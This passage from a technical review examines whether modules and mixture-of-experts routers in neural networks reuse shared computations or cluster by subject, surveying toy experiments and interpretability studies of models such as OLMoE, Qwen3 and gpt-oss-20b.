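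A transformer trained on school mathematics gave similar results. The researchers trained masks on easy examples of five types of problem, including sorting lists of numbers. The masked networks lost accuracy on hard examples that follow the same rules. Hard examples may legitimately need extra weights, such as those for handling longer numbers, so this is weaker evidence than the double-addition result.

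### Measuring how a router divides the work

Since routing is what ordinary networks find difficult, one might expect an architecture with modules and a router to solve the problem. Mittal and colleagues tested this with data from known rules. In the simplest version, an example contains two random inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $c$ that specifies which rule applies:

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2.$$

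One rule might be $3x_1 - x_2$ and another $x_1 + 2x_2$. If $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 2, the first rule gives 1 and the second gives 5. Other versions use rules suited to recurrent networks and to attention, which transformers use to retrieve information from elsewhere in their input.

The researchers compared four types of system. The first is a monolithic network, which has no modules. The second is a modular system with one module per rule, which learns a routing that can depend on both the inputs and the label. The third learns a routing that can depend only on the label. The fourth is given the ideal routing, with one module for each rule. They trained about 20,000 models in all, on tasks with 2 to 32 rules.

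They measured collapse, meaning that some modules get too little work, and specialization, meaning that different rules use different modules. Let $R$ be the number of rules and of modules, $p(m)$ the share of the work that module $m$ does, and $p(m, r)$ the share that it does on rule $r$. If all rules are equally common, two of the measures are

$$C_{\text{worst}} = 1 - R \min_m p(m), \qquad S = 1 - \frac{1}{\log R} \sum_{m, r} p(m, r) \log \frac{p(m, r)}{p(m)\,p(r)}.$$

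The collapse measure $C_{\text{worst}}$ is 0 if all modules do equal work and 1 if any module is idle. The sum in $S$ is the mutual information between modules and rules, which is how much the choice of module reveals about the rule. Lower values of $S$ mean better specialization. A system with four rules and four modules shows why both measures are necessary:

| Routing | Collapse | Specialization measure *S* |
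|---|---|---|
| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |
| One module handles two rules and another is idle | 1 | 0.25 |
| One module handles everything | 1 | 1 |

Mittal and colleagues also compared the whole table of rules and modules with the closest one-to-one matching, and tested whether module use changes with how often each rule occurs.

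Systems with the ideal routing usually performed best and learned fastest. Those that learned their own routing generally beat monolithic networks, but often only slightly, and they showed substantial collapse and poor specialization. Both problems got worse as the number of rules increased, which is also when good specialization helped most. With few rules, monolithic networks sometimes did as well or better. Restricting the router to the label improved performance but improved specialization only slightly, so irrelevant inputs were only part of the difficulty.

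These systems had no load-balancing term, which Mittal and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy for collapse. Modern mixture-of-experts models usually have one, so the amount of collapse found here doesn't predict how many of their experts will be idle. Balancing the load wouldn't ensure specialization, as the second row of the table shows. The rules also came from only one domain. Distinguishing reuse from duplication would require applying the same measures to rules that recur in several domains.

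### Separating modules physically

A designer can limit the connections between modules instead of relying on a router. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) did this in an early version of their two-digit experiment, with 100 neurons per module. The network had to output one digit if both digits were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise.

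If $p$ is the share of possible connections between the modules that are present, the structural modularity of this network is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1 - p}{1 + p}.$$

The maximum is 0.5, for two modules with no connections between them. At 0.35, with about 18% of the possible connections present, the modules had almost no functional specialization.

Specialization is hard to define, so the researchers measured it in three ways. They tested how well a small readout could identify each digit from a module's output, counted how many of the weights in each digit's mask lay in each module, and checked how similar a module's activity remained when one digit stayed the same and the other changed. On the readout and activity measures, specialization began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the connections were present (fewer than 100 of 10,000 in each direction). The mask measure began to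 rise with more connections present, but did not rise substantially until the share fell to about 11%.

In their later study with smaller modules, Béna and Goodman found other conditions that affect specialization. When both modules received both images, they divided the work only if each was so small that it could barely recognize two digits on its own. When the digits in the two images tended to be the same, specialization mostly disappeared, because knowing one digit revealed a lot about the other. Specialization also changed while the network was running, and in densely connected networks it dropped as soon as the modules exchanged information.

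These experiments test separation, which is only half of structural reuse. Both modules did the same type of job, so the specialized solution, with a digit recognizer in each module, duplicates structure. Strict separation could even prevent reuse, because reuse requires information from one domain to reach a module that another domain also uses.

### How much each module should do

Designers can also choose each module's function by hand. Neural module networks answer questions about images by breaking each question into steps and running a module for each step. Answering "Is the green object left of the 2?" requires finding something green, finding a 2 and comparing their positions. Designers could use a separate module for each color, one module for all colors, or one module that handles every kind of step.

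D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, compared networks with one module for everything, one for each group of related jobs (such as recognizing colors or recognizing sizes), and one for every single job. They trained the networks on some of the 450 possible combinations of handwritten digit, color, size and brightness, and tested them on others. All the designs were close to 100% accurate on familiar combinations but much worse on new ones. Using one module per group worked best, by around 15 percentage points in some cases.

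Ten times as much training data did not improve accuracy on new combinations or change the ranking, so modules for single jobs probably didn't do worse just because each receives fewer examples. The position of the modules mattered more than the amount of data. Dividing only the image encoder, which extracts visual features at the start, worked better than dividing only the later stages.

D'Amario and colleagues then divided the encoder of an existing system, Vector-NMN, and tested it on CLEVR-CoGenT, a set of images in which cubes and cylinders swap colors between training and testing. Accuracy rose from 73.2% to 77.3% on new combinations but fell from 98.0% to 94.4% on familiar combinations. It also rose from 40% to 52% on questions about an object's shape, but fell from 89% to 79% on questions about whether two shapes matched.

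The most useful module to reuse may be broader than the smallest identifiable sub-problem. For example, a module that handles prerequisites, deadlines and priorities might be more realistic than one for prerequisites alone. However, the researchers chose the groups rather than letting the networks discover them, and also supplied the correct sequence of steps for each question.

Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025), in *How Can Knowledge of a Task’s Modular Structure Improve Generalization*, compared networks given different amounts of information about a task's structure, from dense networks given none to hierarchical ones that used the same module wherever a sub-function recurred. Reusing modules significantly improved learning efficiency and generalization, especially when data were scarce. This supports the claim that reuse saves data, but it doesn't show that a network would find the reuse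 without help, because the designer built it in.

### Good modules that the router fails to find

A system can fail on a new combination because it lacks the right modules, or because it has them but selects the wrong ones. Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues separated these two kinds of failure in *Attention for Compositional Modularity* (2022). Their tasks apply two operations in a row. For example, the system might have to add 0.1 and 0.04, then multiply the result by 0.1 to get 0.014.

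The system had 30 modules and chose one from the same pool at each of two steps, so a module could do its operation at either step. The researchers used up to 15 operations. They trained the system on most pairs of operations and held out as many pairs as there were operations. With ten operations, for example, they held out ten of the 100 pairs.

All the modular systems did better on the held-out pairs than one large network, but only one modular system reliably did well. It received a hint about which input named the operation for the current step, though it still had to learn which module to use for each operation. Without the hint, a router had to learn to choose modules based on the operation names rather than the numbers. Some routers used both, so they spread each operation over many modules. Limiting a router to one input at a time made its choices much more specialized.

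To find out whether the modules were at fault, Ostapenko and colleagues tried all 900 possible paths on the held-out pairs. The lowest error they found was very small for every modular system. This test may slightly overstate how good the modules are, since with so many paths a wrong one can come close to the right answer by luck. But the researchers also replaced the learned modules with perfect ones, each programmed to do one operation, and trained only the router. Even then, only the router with the hint learned to choose perfectly.

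The researchers had expected scarce data to encourage reuse, because a system with few examples of each pair can't train a separate module well for each. They found no such general effect. More data improved specialization in the system with the hint and in one other, but often worsened it in routers that already specialized poorly. This doesn't contradict Patil and colleagues' result, because their network had reuse built in. Scarce data may make reuse more valuable without making a system more likely to learn it.

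Bakermans and colleagues' system searches for the right modules when a new task arrives, so it doesn't need a perfect router. In one experiment, the system transforms a list of six numbers by shifting them around by zero to five places. Each task consists of three different shifts in sequence, each repeated for three to five steps. The system has six small recurrent modules and a gating network that predicts which module is likely to come next, and it is not told which task it is doing.

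At each step, the system tracks many possible sequences of modules, compares their outputs with the correct output, and keeps the sequences that fit. After training, each module matched one of the six shifts, and the gating network had learned how long each shift lasts. The system could then infer a new sequence from a single example without changing any weights, even when it received the correct output at only a few steps. An ordinary recurrent network given a label for each task learned the training tasks but failed on new ones.

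This is clear evidence that training can produce reusable modules, but the conditions were favorable. The system had exactly as many modules as there were operations, and small initial weights helped stabilize training. It also needed some correct outputs from the new task to select its modules. A mixture-of-experts router has to select experts before the model produces an answer, so this result doesn't suggest that such a router would work on new combinations.

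### When modules specialize in subjects

Modules can also specialize without learning reusable operations. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a layer of an image classifier into modules and let only the most active one process each image. They added two terms to the training objective, one rewarding a clear choice of module for each image and the other rewarding equal use of the modules across images. Neither term uses the images' labels.

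On 100 types of object, the modules came to specialize in broad categories such as dogs or vehicles. Related types reached the same module about three times as often as by chance. With four modules, the mutual information between the module and the type of object was 0.65, out of a maximum of about 1.39, compared with 0.04 in an ordinary network. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 57.8%. With 8 or 16 modules, the categories mostly split into narrower ones.

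The researchers also removed each module and measured how much accuracy fell on the types of object it usually handled and on all other types. In the second hidden layer, accuracy fell by 22.4 points on a module's own types and 11.4 on the rest, a gap of 11.0. But an ordinary network divided into arbitrary blocks had almost the same gap, 10.6 points. The third hidden layer gave better evidence, with a gap of 18.2 points compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network. The gap is therefore informative only when compared with the gap in a network that never learned to use modules.

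Csordás and colleagues found related behavior in image classifiers without built-in modules. Removing the weights that only one class needed reduced accuracy on that class by 40 to 60% in a small network and by almost 100% in a network with 110 layers. Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly.

Sorting by category is expected in these experiments because the network is trained only to classify images, and different images mainly need different features. The researchers did not make any operation recur across unrelated categories, so the modules had little opportunity to show structural reuse. The result does show that training for confident, balanced routing can lead to clustering by subject, even though the routing terms don't refer to subjects.

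### From small networks to large ones

All these systems are tiny compared with current language models, and most received a lot of help.

| Study | Size of the system | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues, arithmetic | 2,000 neurons per layer in the main feedforward network, about 12 million weights | Separate or shared inputs and outputs |
| Mittal and colleagues | 2 to 32 modules | One module per rule and a label for the rule |
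| Béna and Goodman, 2021 | Two modules of 100 neurons | One image per module |
| D'Amario and colleagues | Small image networks, plus a 101-layer pretrained network for CLEVR | The groups and the sequence of steps |
| Ostapenko and colleagues | 30 modules, each two layers deep and 300 neurons wide | The number of steps and the names of the operations |
| Bakermans and colleagues | Six modules and a gating network, 32 neurons each | The correct number of modules |
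| Rossigneux and Haroun | Mainly one or two layers of 512 neurons, in 4 to 16 modules | Pressure for balanced, confident routing |

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is more than 200,000 times the size of the main feedforward network that Csordás and colleagues used for arithmetic. It is hard to predict how this difference affects reuse, because a larger model has more room for duplicates but also far more to learn. Csordás and colleagues found more sharing in networks that couldn't fit their data well, and no language model fits its training text perfectly, so even a large model could have too little capacity for its data. The amount of duplication in a small network is therefore weak evidence about the amount in a large one.

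Some of the methods don't scale either. Ostapenko and colleagues could try all 900 paths through their system. In a single layer of K3, there are about 7 × 10³³ ways to choose 16 experts from 896, so nobody can try them all to check whether a better path exists. A weight mask needs an extra adjustable number for every weight, which takes a lot of memory and compute for a model of this size. Masking whole experts is more practical, but it would miss two copies of an operation inside one expert.

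Language also lacks the clear labels that made routing easier in several of these experiments. A recipe has no separate input that names the operation "put these steps in order", so the router has to find that information in the hidden state. This resembles the harder condition in Ostapenko and colleagues' experiment, where routers without a hint often responded to irrelevant inputs. A language model has far more data from which to learn what is relevant, but these experiments can't establish whether that is enough.

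## Observation: which inputs reach which experts in large language models

Nobody has labeled the sub-problems in the text that large language models learn from, so researchers usually start with the easier task of comparing which experts are used for different subjects. They run texts on known subjects through a trained model and record which experts process each token. The router makes these choices anyway, so recording them takes little extra work.

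The first reports, all from 2024, disagreed. Mixtral's developers saw no obvious link between topics and experts. The OpenMoE team found that routing depended mostly on the token itself, regardless of context, while the OLMoE team found that texts from different domains went to clearly different experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that the disagreement is partly due to how the models were made. Mixtral's experts probably started as copies of one trained network, and OpenMoE may not have trained long enough for context to affect routing. They also point out that such reports were mainly meant to check that the experts had not become redundant.

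### A few experts that every subject uses

Studies from 2026 use finer measurements, but they still disagree. *The Illusion of Specialization* argues for a general core. The researchers gave three models, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains. For each question and layer, they recorded how strongly the router favored each expert, then averaged the results within each domain.

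The experts with the highest averages were almost the same in every domain. The researchers measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts two domains share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.87 in all three models. In a model that uses eight experts per token, this means two domains typically share seven or eight of their top eight.

A layer's "standing committee" consists of the experts that rank near the top in more than 80% of the domains and whose rank stays steady. Committees had one to five members. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the router's total weight. That model also has two shared experts, so a built-in core does not prevent another from forming. At the other extreme, the committee in one layer of OLMoE was a single expert with 14.5% of the weight.

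Load balancing doesn't rule out such a committee, because it evens out the use of experts over large amounts of training text, whereas these committees dominate at one position in one kind of text. By default, the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same words whatever the subject, so some of the similarity in routing between domains may come from the format.

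A second test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite supports this suspicion. The researchers used web pages in ten languages, divided into four groups such as European and Asian languages, and again found committees of one to four experts. In the 14 layers for which they list committees on both kinds of text, only 8 of the 28 members on web pages had also been members on exam questions. Chance would produce about one match, so there is some evidence of a core of experts used for both kinds of text. The other members seem to be specific to one kind of text.

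The researchers also suppressed the committee in one layer at a time. In three representative layers, this reduced exam accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%. They did not suppress other frequently used experts for comparison, so the result doesn't show that committee members matter more than those experts.

### Why similar tokens reach similar experts

Tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores from the router, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick derive a limit on how far apart the scores of two tokens can be. Let $h_i$ and $h_j$ be their hidden states and $W$ the router's table. Let $\Pi$ be a projection that keeps only the directions in which the hidden states in a set of texts vary most. Then

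$$\|Wh_i - Wh_j\| \;\le\; \|W\Pi\| \, \|\Pi(h_i - h_j)\| \;+\; \|W(I - \Pi)(h_i - h_j)\|.$$

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' scores. The first term on the right is the distance between their hidden states in the main directions, times the largest factor by which the router can stretch such a distance. The second term covers the other directions, which usually contribute little.

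The toy router whose table has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) can stretch a distance by a factor of at most 1.73. The hidden states (2, 1) and (1.8, 1.2) are 0.28 apart, so their scores are at most 0.49 apart. Tokens with very different hidden states can still reach the same experts, because the limit sets only a maximum distance between scores. The limit also doesn't apply to the final selection, so if two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a tiny difference in scores can change which one runs.

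In five trained models, web text tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, while tokens with different hidden states had either similar or different scores. The same was true of whole texts in a comparison of 100 web texts with 100 math texts. The math texts had different hidden states from the web texts and used different experts, and some reports of experts that specialize in a domain may reflect only this difference.

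By this argument, the dispute is about the hidden states rather than the router. A router would send ordering steps in recipes and in software guides to the same expert if their hidden states were similar in the directions that affect its scores, and to different experts if the subject dominated those directions. The formula allows both outcomes, so the geometry doesn't favor any of the five explanations.

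Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that hidden states change with context. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the word "apple" reached mostly the same experts in everyday text as in code, but the overlap shrank in later layers. The word alone therefore can't explain routing throughout the model.

They also tested whether the problem a text solves affects which experts are used. Sixty language models had written solutions to 30 questions from a math contest. The researchers ran these solutions through three mixture-of-experts models and compared the sets of experts that did 80% of the work. For solutions to the same question written by different models, the sets overlapped by only about 60%, roughly the same as for solutions to different questions written by the same model. The sets overlapped much more when the same model had written both solutions to the same question.

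On this measure, who wrote a solution affected routing about as much as which problem it solved. This result fits clustering by words or format better than structural reuse. It isn't conclusive, because two models may solve a question by different methods, and a count over a whole solution could hide a single step that always goes to the same expert.

The experts a model uses can also depend on whether it is reading or writing. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated the same experts while the model was reading them. Once the model began to answer the question, its use of experts diverged from its use for the passage. In a related test, the researchers used a single paragraph to choose 12 of the 32 experts and removed the rest from the last two layers. The model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts from four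 topics, but it rose substantially on text that included answers. They suspect that the hidden states at the end of the model already encode the standard phrases that begin its answers. A study that records only prompts can therefore find a general core of experts that does not persist when the model writes.

### What load balancing does to subjects

Load balancing influences which differences between hidden states the router uses. To show how, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick write each hidden state as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is a part that all the tokens have in common and $\xi_i$ is the rest. They prove, for a simplified balancing term and small scores, that a router close to perfect balance must satisfy

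$$W\mu \approx c\,(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$$

for some number $c$. The common part then adds the same amount to every expert's score and has no effect on which experts win.

Suppose instead that the common part adds 5 to the score of expert 1 and nothing to the others. Expert 1 would process nearly every token. The balancing term penalizes this, so training changes the router's table until the advantage disappears. In real training, the model must also predict text well, so the advantage should only partly disappear.

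Hidden states in gpt-oss-20b become more alike with depth, but in the deeper layers the router responds little to what they share, and its choices remain varied. Trinity-Mini, a model trained without a balancing loss, did not show this weak response to what hidden states share. But its developers also used a different optimizer, and its hidden states didn't become more alike with depth, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss.

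What the tokens have in common depends on which texts the system balances over. If it balances over a few documents about cooking, the common part includes cooking, and the router learns to ignore the subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think this could explain why Qiu and colleagues found earlier that balancing over small batches erased the differences between topics. *RouterInterp* similarly argues that when a batch covers few subjects, balancing forces each subject's tokens to spread over all the experts.

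Load balancing over small batches thus works against domain clustering. The router can still sort tokens by anything that varies within a document, including grammar, punctuation and the computation each token needs. Load balancing therefore doesn't favor structural reuse over sorting by words.

### Narrow tasks or unrelated collections

Counting experts by subject can only find a division that the researcher already had in mind. Herbst and colleagues instead asked a language model to describe each expert, based on the 20 passages in which the expert had the most influence and the words that the expert made more likely. They measured an expert's influence on a token as the size of its output multiplied by the router's weight. A separate run of the language model then used only the description to identify which of 20 new passages had activated the expert.

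Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines the share of identified passages that are correct with the share of correct passages that are identified. The descriptions were usually narrow. One expert in OLMoE completed chemical names such as "glutamine", and another filled in the rules of role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B handled the provinces and counties of Iran, and one in ERNIE-4.5 predicted what follows "and", "or" and "but".

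These experts fit different explanations. The Iranian geography expert fits domain clustering with very small domains. The chemical expert depends on particular word endings. The expert for "and" and "or" may do the same grammatical job in any subject, which would make it a candidate for structural reuse. But it also responds to a short list of words, so it fits clustering by words just as well.

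Herbst and colleagues also grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters, varying the number from 10 to 5,000, and measured how far each expert's output differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, experts looked much more specialized with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which the researchers take as evidence against specialization in broad domains. However, some increase was almost certain because merging clusters can only hide differences. Only the size of the increase is informative, and it is hard to judge without knowing how large an increase a true domain expert would show.

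*RouterInterp* challenges both the idea of one task per expert and the way Herbst and colleagues scored it. A scorer that accepts every passage gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the passages are positive, as in their test, but only 0.26 when 15% are positive, as in the *RouterInterp* test. On the *RouterInterp* test, the method of Herbst and colleagues scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. On OLMoE it did worse than a list of each expert's most common tokens, partly because 19% of its descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero.

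RouterInterp starts from the inputs that reach an expert. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state with a few active features out of tens of thousands, most of which a person can interpret. For each expert, it takes the 20 features that best predict when the router will select that expert. It then sorts short descriptions of all the features into about 50 groups by meaning and counts how many groups each expert's features fall into.

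An expert for one coherent domain would have all 20 of its features in one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 groups. The average was 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, in one deep layer of each. The experts are therefore more coherent than random collections of features but much less coherent than an expert for a single domain would be. One expert responded to C++ preprocessor directives as well as to herbs and spices.

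The researchers think it makes sense to put unrelated features in the same expert, because one expert can handle two features with little interference if they rarely occur together. Such an expert would perform a separate operation for each feature.

But sorting descriptions by meaning separates programming from cooking even if the expert does the same thing in both. An expert that put steps in order in 11 different subjects could get the same score as one with 11 unrelated jobs. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether experts group tokens with similar content or tokens that need similar processing. Their result is strong evidence against experts specializing in broad domains, but it doesn't settle whether experts reuse the same structure across subjects.

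Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found more order with the same kind of tool. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so they could calculate how much each expert contributed to each of about a million features.

Experts' contributions to features were more concentrated than the router's weights. In layer 30, the highest router weight for a token averaged 0.23, while the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions. More than half of all features had exactly one dominant expert, meaning one whose average share was at least 20%. Two experts rarely dominated the same features, and at least 37% of expert pairs had no dominated features in common.

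Zhuo and colleagues had a language model interpret each expert's features in layer 30. The experts fell into 11 domains of very different sizes, the largest of which were computing, mathematics and text formatting. Experts also specialized within each domain. For example, Java and web page code had separate experts. This is the best recent evidence for domain clustering in a model that was not trained for it.

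The two studies may both be right. RouterInterp examined what brings tokens to an expert, in models with 32 or 64 experts per layer, while Zhuo and colleagues examined what an expert adds to the output, in a model with 128. An expert could receive many unrelated kinds of tokens but contribute much to the output for only a few of them. Having more experts may also let each one be more coherent, as RouterInterp notes from earlier work.

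However, experts with separate features may still perform the same computation. If one expert dominated a feature for closing brackets in Java and another dominated a feature for closing brackets in LaTeX, the features would not overlap even though both experts had learned the same operation. Duplicated structure would therefore also produce this finding.

### Inside the experts

An expert is itself a network with hundreds or thousands of neurons, so two domains could use the same expert without using the same part of it. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, from November 2026, measures this in six models. The importance of neuron $i$ for a set of texts $D$ is

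$$I_i(D) = \|w_i\| \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \big(g(t)\, a_i(t)\big)^2}.$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$, and $g(t)$ is the router's weight for the neuron's expert, which is zero if the router did not select that expert. The vector $w_i$ contains the weights from the neuron to the expert's output, and $\|w_i\|$ is its length. A neuron is important if it often contributes a lot to the layer's output.

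The researchers used nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of free text and one of multiple-choice questions, and code had one group of free text. They split each group's 128 documents into halves and, for each half, selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in each layer.

The two halves of a group shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, depending on the model, while two different groups shared 15% to 24%. Random selection would give about 6%. Which neurons are selected therefore depends heavily on the kind of text, but some are selected for more than one kind.

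Some of that overlap could come from the choice of experts alone. If both halves of a group rely on the same few experts, they will share some neurons by accident. To correct for this, the researchers calculated the overlap they would expect if each half kept its number of selected neurons in every expert but drew them at random within it. With $c_e$ and $c'_e$ for the two numbers in expert $e$, $N$ for the neurons per expert and $k$ for the total number selected, the expected overlap is

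$$O_{\text{count}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_e \frac{c_e\, c'_e}{N}.$$

Suppose two experts have four neurons each, and two halves both select three neurons from the first expert and one from the second. The expected overlap is (9/4 + 1/4) / 4, or 62.5%, although nothing links the halves except their use of experts. Without that link, it would be 50%.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this baseline was 37.7% and the actual overlap between halves was 66.1%. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the figures were 17.7% and 57.8%. The halves therefore matched on particular neurons, not only on experts.

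If the neurons in each expert had the same order of importance for every domain, and domains differed only in how many neurons they used in each expert, two different groups of text could overlap by 29% to 49%, depending on the model. The actual overlap was much lower, at 15% to 24%, so two domains that use the same expert rely largely on different neurons within it. The overlap was still higher than random selection within experts would give, so some neurons serve several domains.

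A shared expert is therefore weak evidence of a shared computation. Two tasks that use different neurons may still share a computation, since the same operation might use different neurons for different content.

### The effects of format and common words

Four of the subjects appear as both free text and multiple-choice questions, so the nine groups can also be used to compare subject with format. The table counts Chinese as a subject and gives averages over the six models and four selection rates, from 1% to 12.5% of neurons.

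| Texts compared | Overlap of important neurons |
|---|---|
| Same subject, both multiple-choice | 67% |
| Same subject, both free text | 61% |
| Same subject, one in each format | 35% |
| Different subjects, both multiple-choice | 21% |
| Different subjects, both free text | 15% |

Changing the format cuts the overlap by almost half, and changing the subject cuts it by more. Any study that mixes formats will therefore confound format with subject. The results support clustering by domain, with a substantial effect of format, but the comparison has confounds of its own. The two formats came from different datasets, and the multiple-choice mathematics group includes science questions. Different subjects also tend to require different computations, so the drop between subjects could partly reflect a change of sub-problem.

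To check whether vocabulary explained the differences, the researchers repeated the measurement using only the kinds of token that occurred in both halves of all nine groups. Only 6 to 11 kinds qualified, but they made up 9% to 16% of all tokens. With this restriction, the overlap between different groups rose, for example from 24% to 48% in OLMoE, so common words account for some of the neurons that domains share. But the gap between same-group and different-group overlap was still 74% to 91% of its original size.

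The same token therefore activates different neurons in different kinds of text, which a purely word-based account can't explain. But the check doesn't show which feature of the context causes the difference. A comma in a medical question and a comma in a program differ in the topic and layout of the surrounding text, and in what the model has to do next.

### Training experts to cluster by subject

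Designers can at least partly control how experts divide the work. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min limited each document to a pool of experts, and the experts came to group by subject. To choose the pool, the system averages the router's scores for each expert over the whole document and keeps the experts with the highest averages. In a model with 128 experts, a document might have a pool of 32, from which the router selects eight for each token.

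No one labels the documents by subject, but documents about similar things tend to get similar pools, so the experts in those pools receive more text of that kind and become better at it. The researchers varied the size of the pool at random, which lets the finished model work with different numbers of experts. They also had to balance the load over many documents at once, because balancing over a few made training unstable and would spread each document's tokens over many experts, which the pool is meant to prevent.

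EMO and a standard model with the same architecture were trained on the same trillion tokens. Each model was then scored on how similarly it used its experts for each pair of 24 subjects, with 1 meaning identical use. Most pairs scored above 0.6 in the standard model, while most scored below 0.4 in EMO, especially in its later layers.

Despite this, the models performed about equally well. EMO scored 42.8% on MMLU against the standard model's 42.4%, and 12.0% against 13.9% on a set of school mathematics problems. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how its experts divide the work, and results from one model may not hold for another trained with a different objective.

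EMO's method could encourage duplicated structure. If a recipe and an installation guide have pools with no expert in common, the model has to learn how to order steps separately in each pool. To encourage structural reuse, a designer would need a training signal that links tasks with the same sub-problem, which document boundaries don't provide.

### Why routing records can't establish reuse

None of these studies labeled its texts by sub-problem, and subjects differ in which sub-problems they contain. Suppose there are 100 passages about cooking and 100 about software. Of the cooking passages, 80 involve putting steps in order and 20 involve adding quantities, while the software passages have the reverse mix. Expert A processes 80 of the cooking passages and 20 of the software passages, so it looks like a cooking expert. The table shows three ways this result could arise.

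| What expert A responds to | Cooking: order (80) | Cooking: add (20) | Software: order (20) | Software: add (80) | All cooking | All software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly cooking | 64 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 80 | 20 |
| Ordering, in any domain | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Numbered lists, which only the ordering passages use | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20 |

A record by domain contains only the last two columns, which are identical in every row, so more passages of the same kind would not help. Labeling the sub-problems would separate the cooking expert from the other two, but the researcher would also have to vary the layout to tell an expert for ordering from an expert for lists.

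Conclusions about shared experts have the same problem. MMLU questions on law and chemistry cover different subjects but have the same layout, and both require the model to choose one of several answers. An expert that responds to both could belong to a general core, recognize the layout, or perform a computation that multiple-choice questions need. *The Illusion of Specialization* treats such an expert as part of a core, but the routing data are consistent with all three explanations.

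Better labels still wouldn't show what happens inside an expert. Even if expert A processed every ordering passage in both domains, regardless of words and layout, the two domains could use mostly different neurons within it. Counting selections also weights experts equally, whether they contribute a lot or almost nothing.

Routing records are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. If cooking and software passages that involve ordering never reached the same expert in any layer, no single expert could be doing the ordering for both. The model might still use the same components outside its experts to do that work.

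## Matched inputs and interventions: changing one thing at a time in expert routing

Researchers can start to separate the effects of subject, wording, layout and sub-problem by comparing inputs that match in all but one respect. They can also override the router and see whether the output changes.

### The same text in different languages

A translation changes the words of a text but keeps its meaning. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, took passages that exist in many languages and ran them through four models. For each passage and layer, they averaged the router's weights over all tokens to get each expert's share of the work. They then compared the shares for the English passage, $q$, with those for its translation, $q'$:

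$$D = \frac{\mathrm{JS}(q, q')}{\log E - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(q) + H(q')\big)}.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS, is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. $E$ is the number of experts, and the entropy $H$ measures how evenly the router spreads work over them. The denominator corrects for routers concentrating their weights more in later layers, which would otherwise distort comparisons between layers. Suppose a layer has four experts and the English passage uses experts 1 and 2 equally. $D$ is 0 if the translation does the same, 0.5 if it uses experts 1 and 3 equally, and 1 if it uses experts 3 and 4 equally.

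In Qwen3-30B-A3B, routing for all 12 languages diverged from English routing much more in the first and last layers than in the middle. The other models showed broadly the same pattern, with some exceptions. OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, showed it clearly only for languages it could handle, such as French and Chinese. The better a model's reading comprehension in a language, the more closely its routing resembled English routing. In OLMoE's middle layers, the correlation between divergence and reading comprehension ranged from −0.80 to −0.95. In gpt-oss-20b it was weaker, from −0.40 to −0.60.

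Sorting by words can't explain why Chinese and English versions of the same passage use similar experts in the middle layers. But translation keeps both the topic and the sub-problem, so domain clustering and structural reuse both predict this result. A general core would predict it too, although another comparison suggests that a core isn't the whole explanation. When Bandarkar and colleagues compared math and medical texts with general English texts, routing tended to differ most in the middle layers, so the subject seems to matter most in the layers where language matters least. This pattern was weaker than the one across languages, and the texts came from datasets with different formats, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the subject.

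### The same word with different meanings

Researchers can also keep the word and change its meaning. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, with either the same sense or different senses. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models to define the word in context, and counted how many experts the two sentences shared in each layer. To compare models of different sizes, they corrected for chance:

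$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed overlap} - \text{expected overlap}}{\text{maximum overlap} - \text{expected overlap}}.$$

DeepSeek-R1 picks 8 of 256 experts, so two random selections share 0.25 experts on average, and sharing one expert gives a score of about 0.10. Mixtral picks 2 of 8, so two random selections share 0.5 experts on average, and sharing one gives a score of 0.33.

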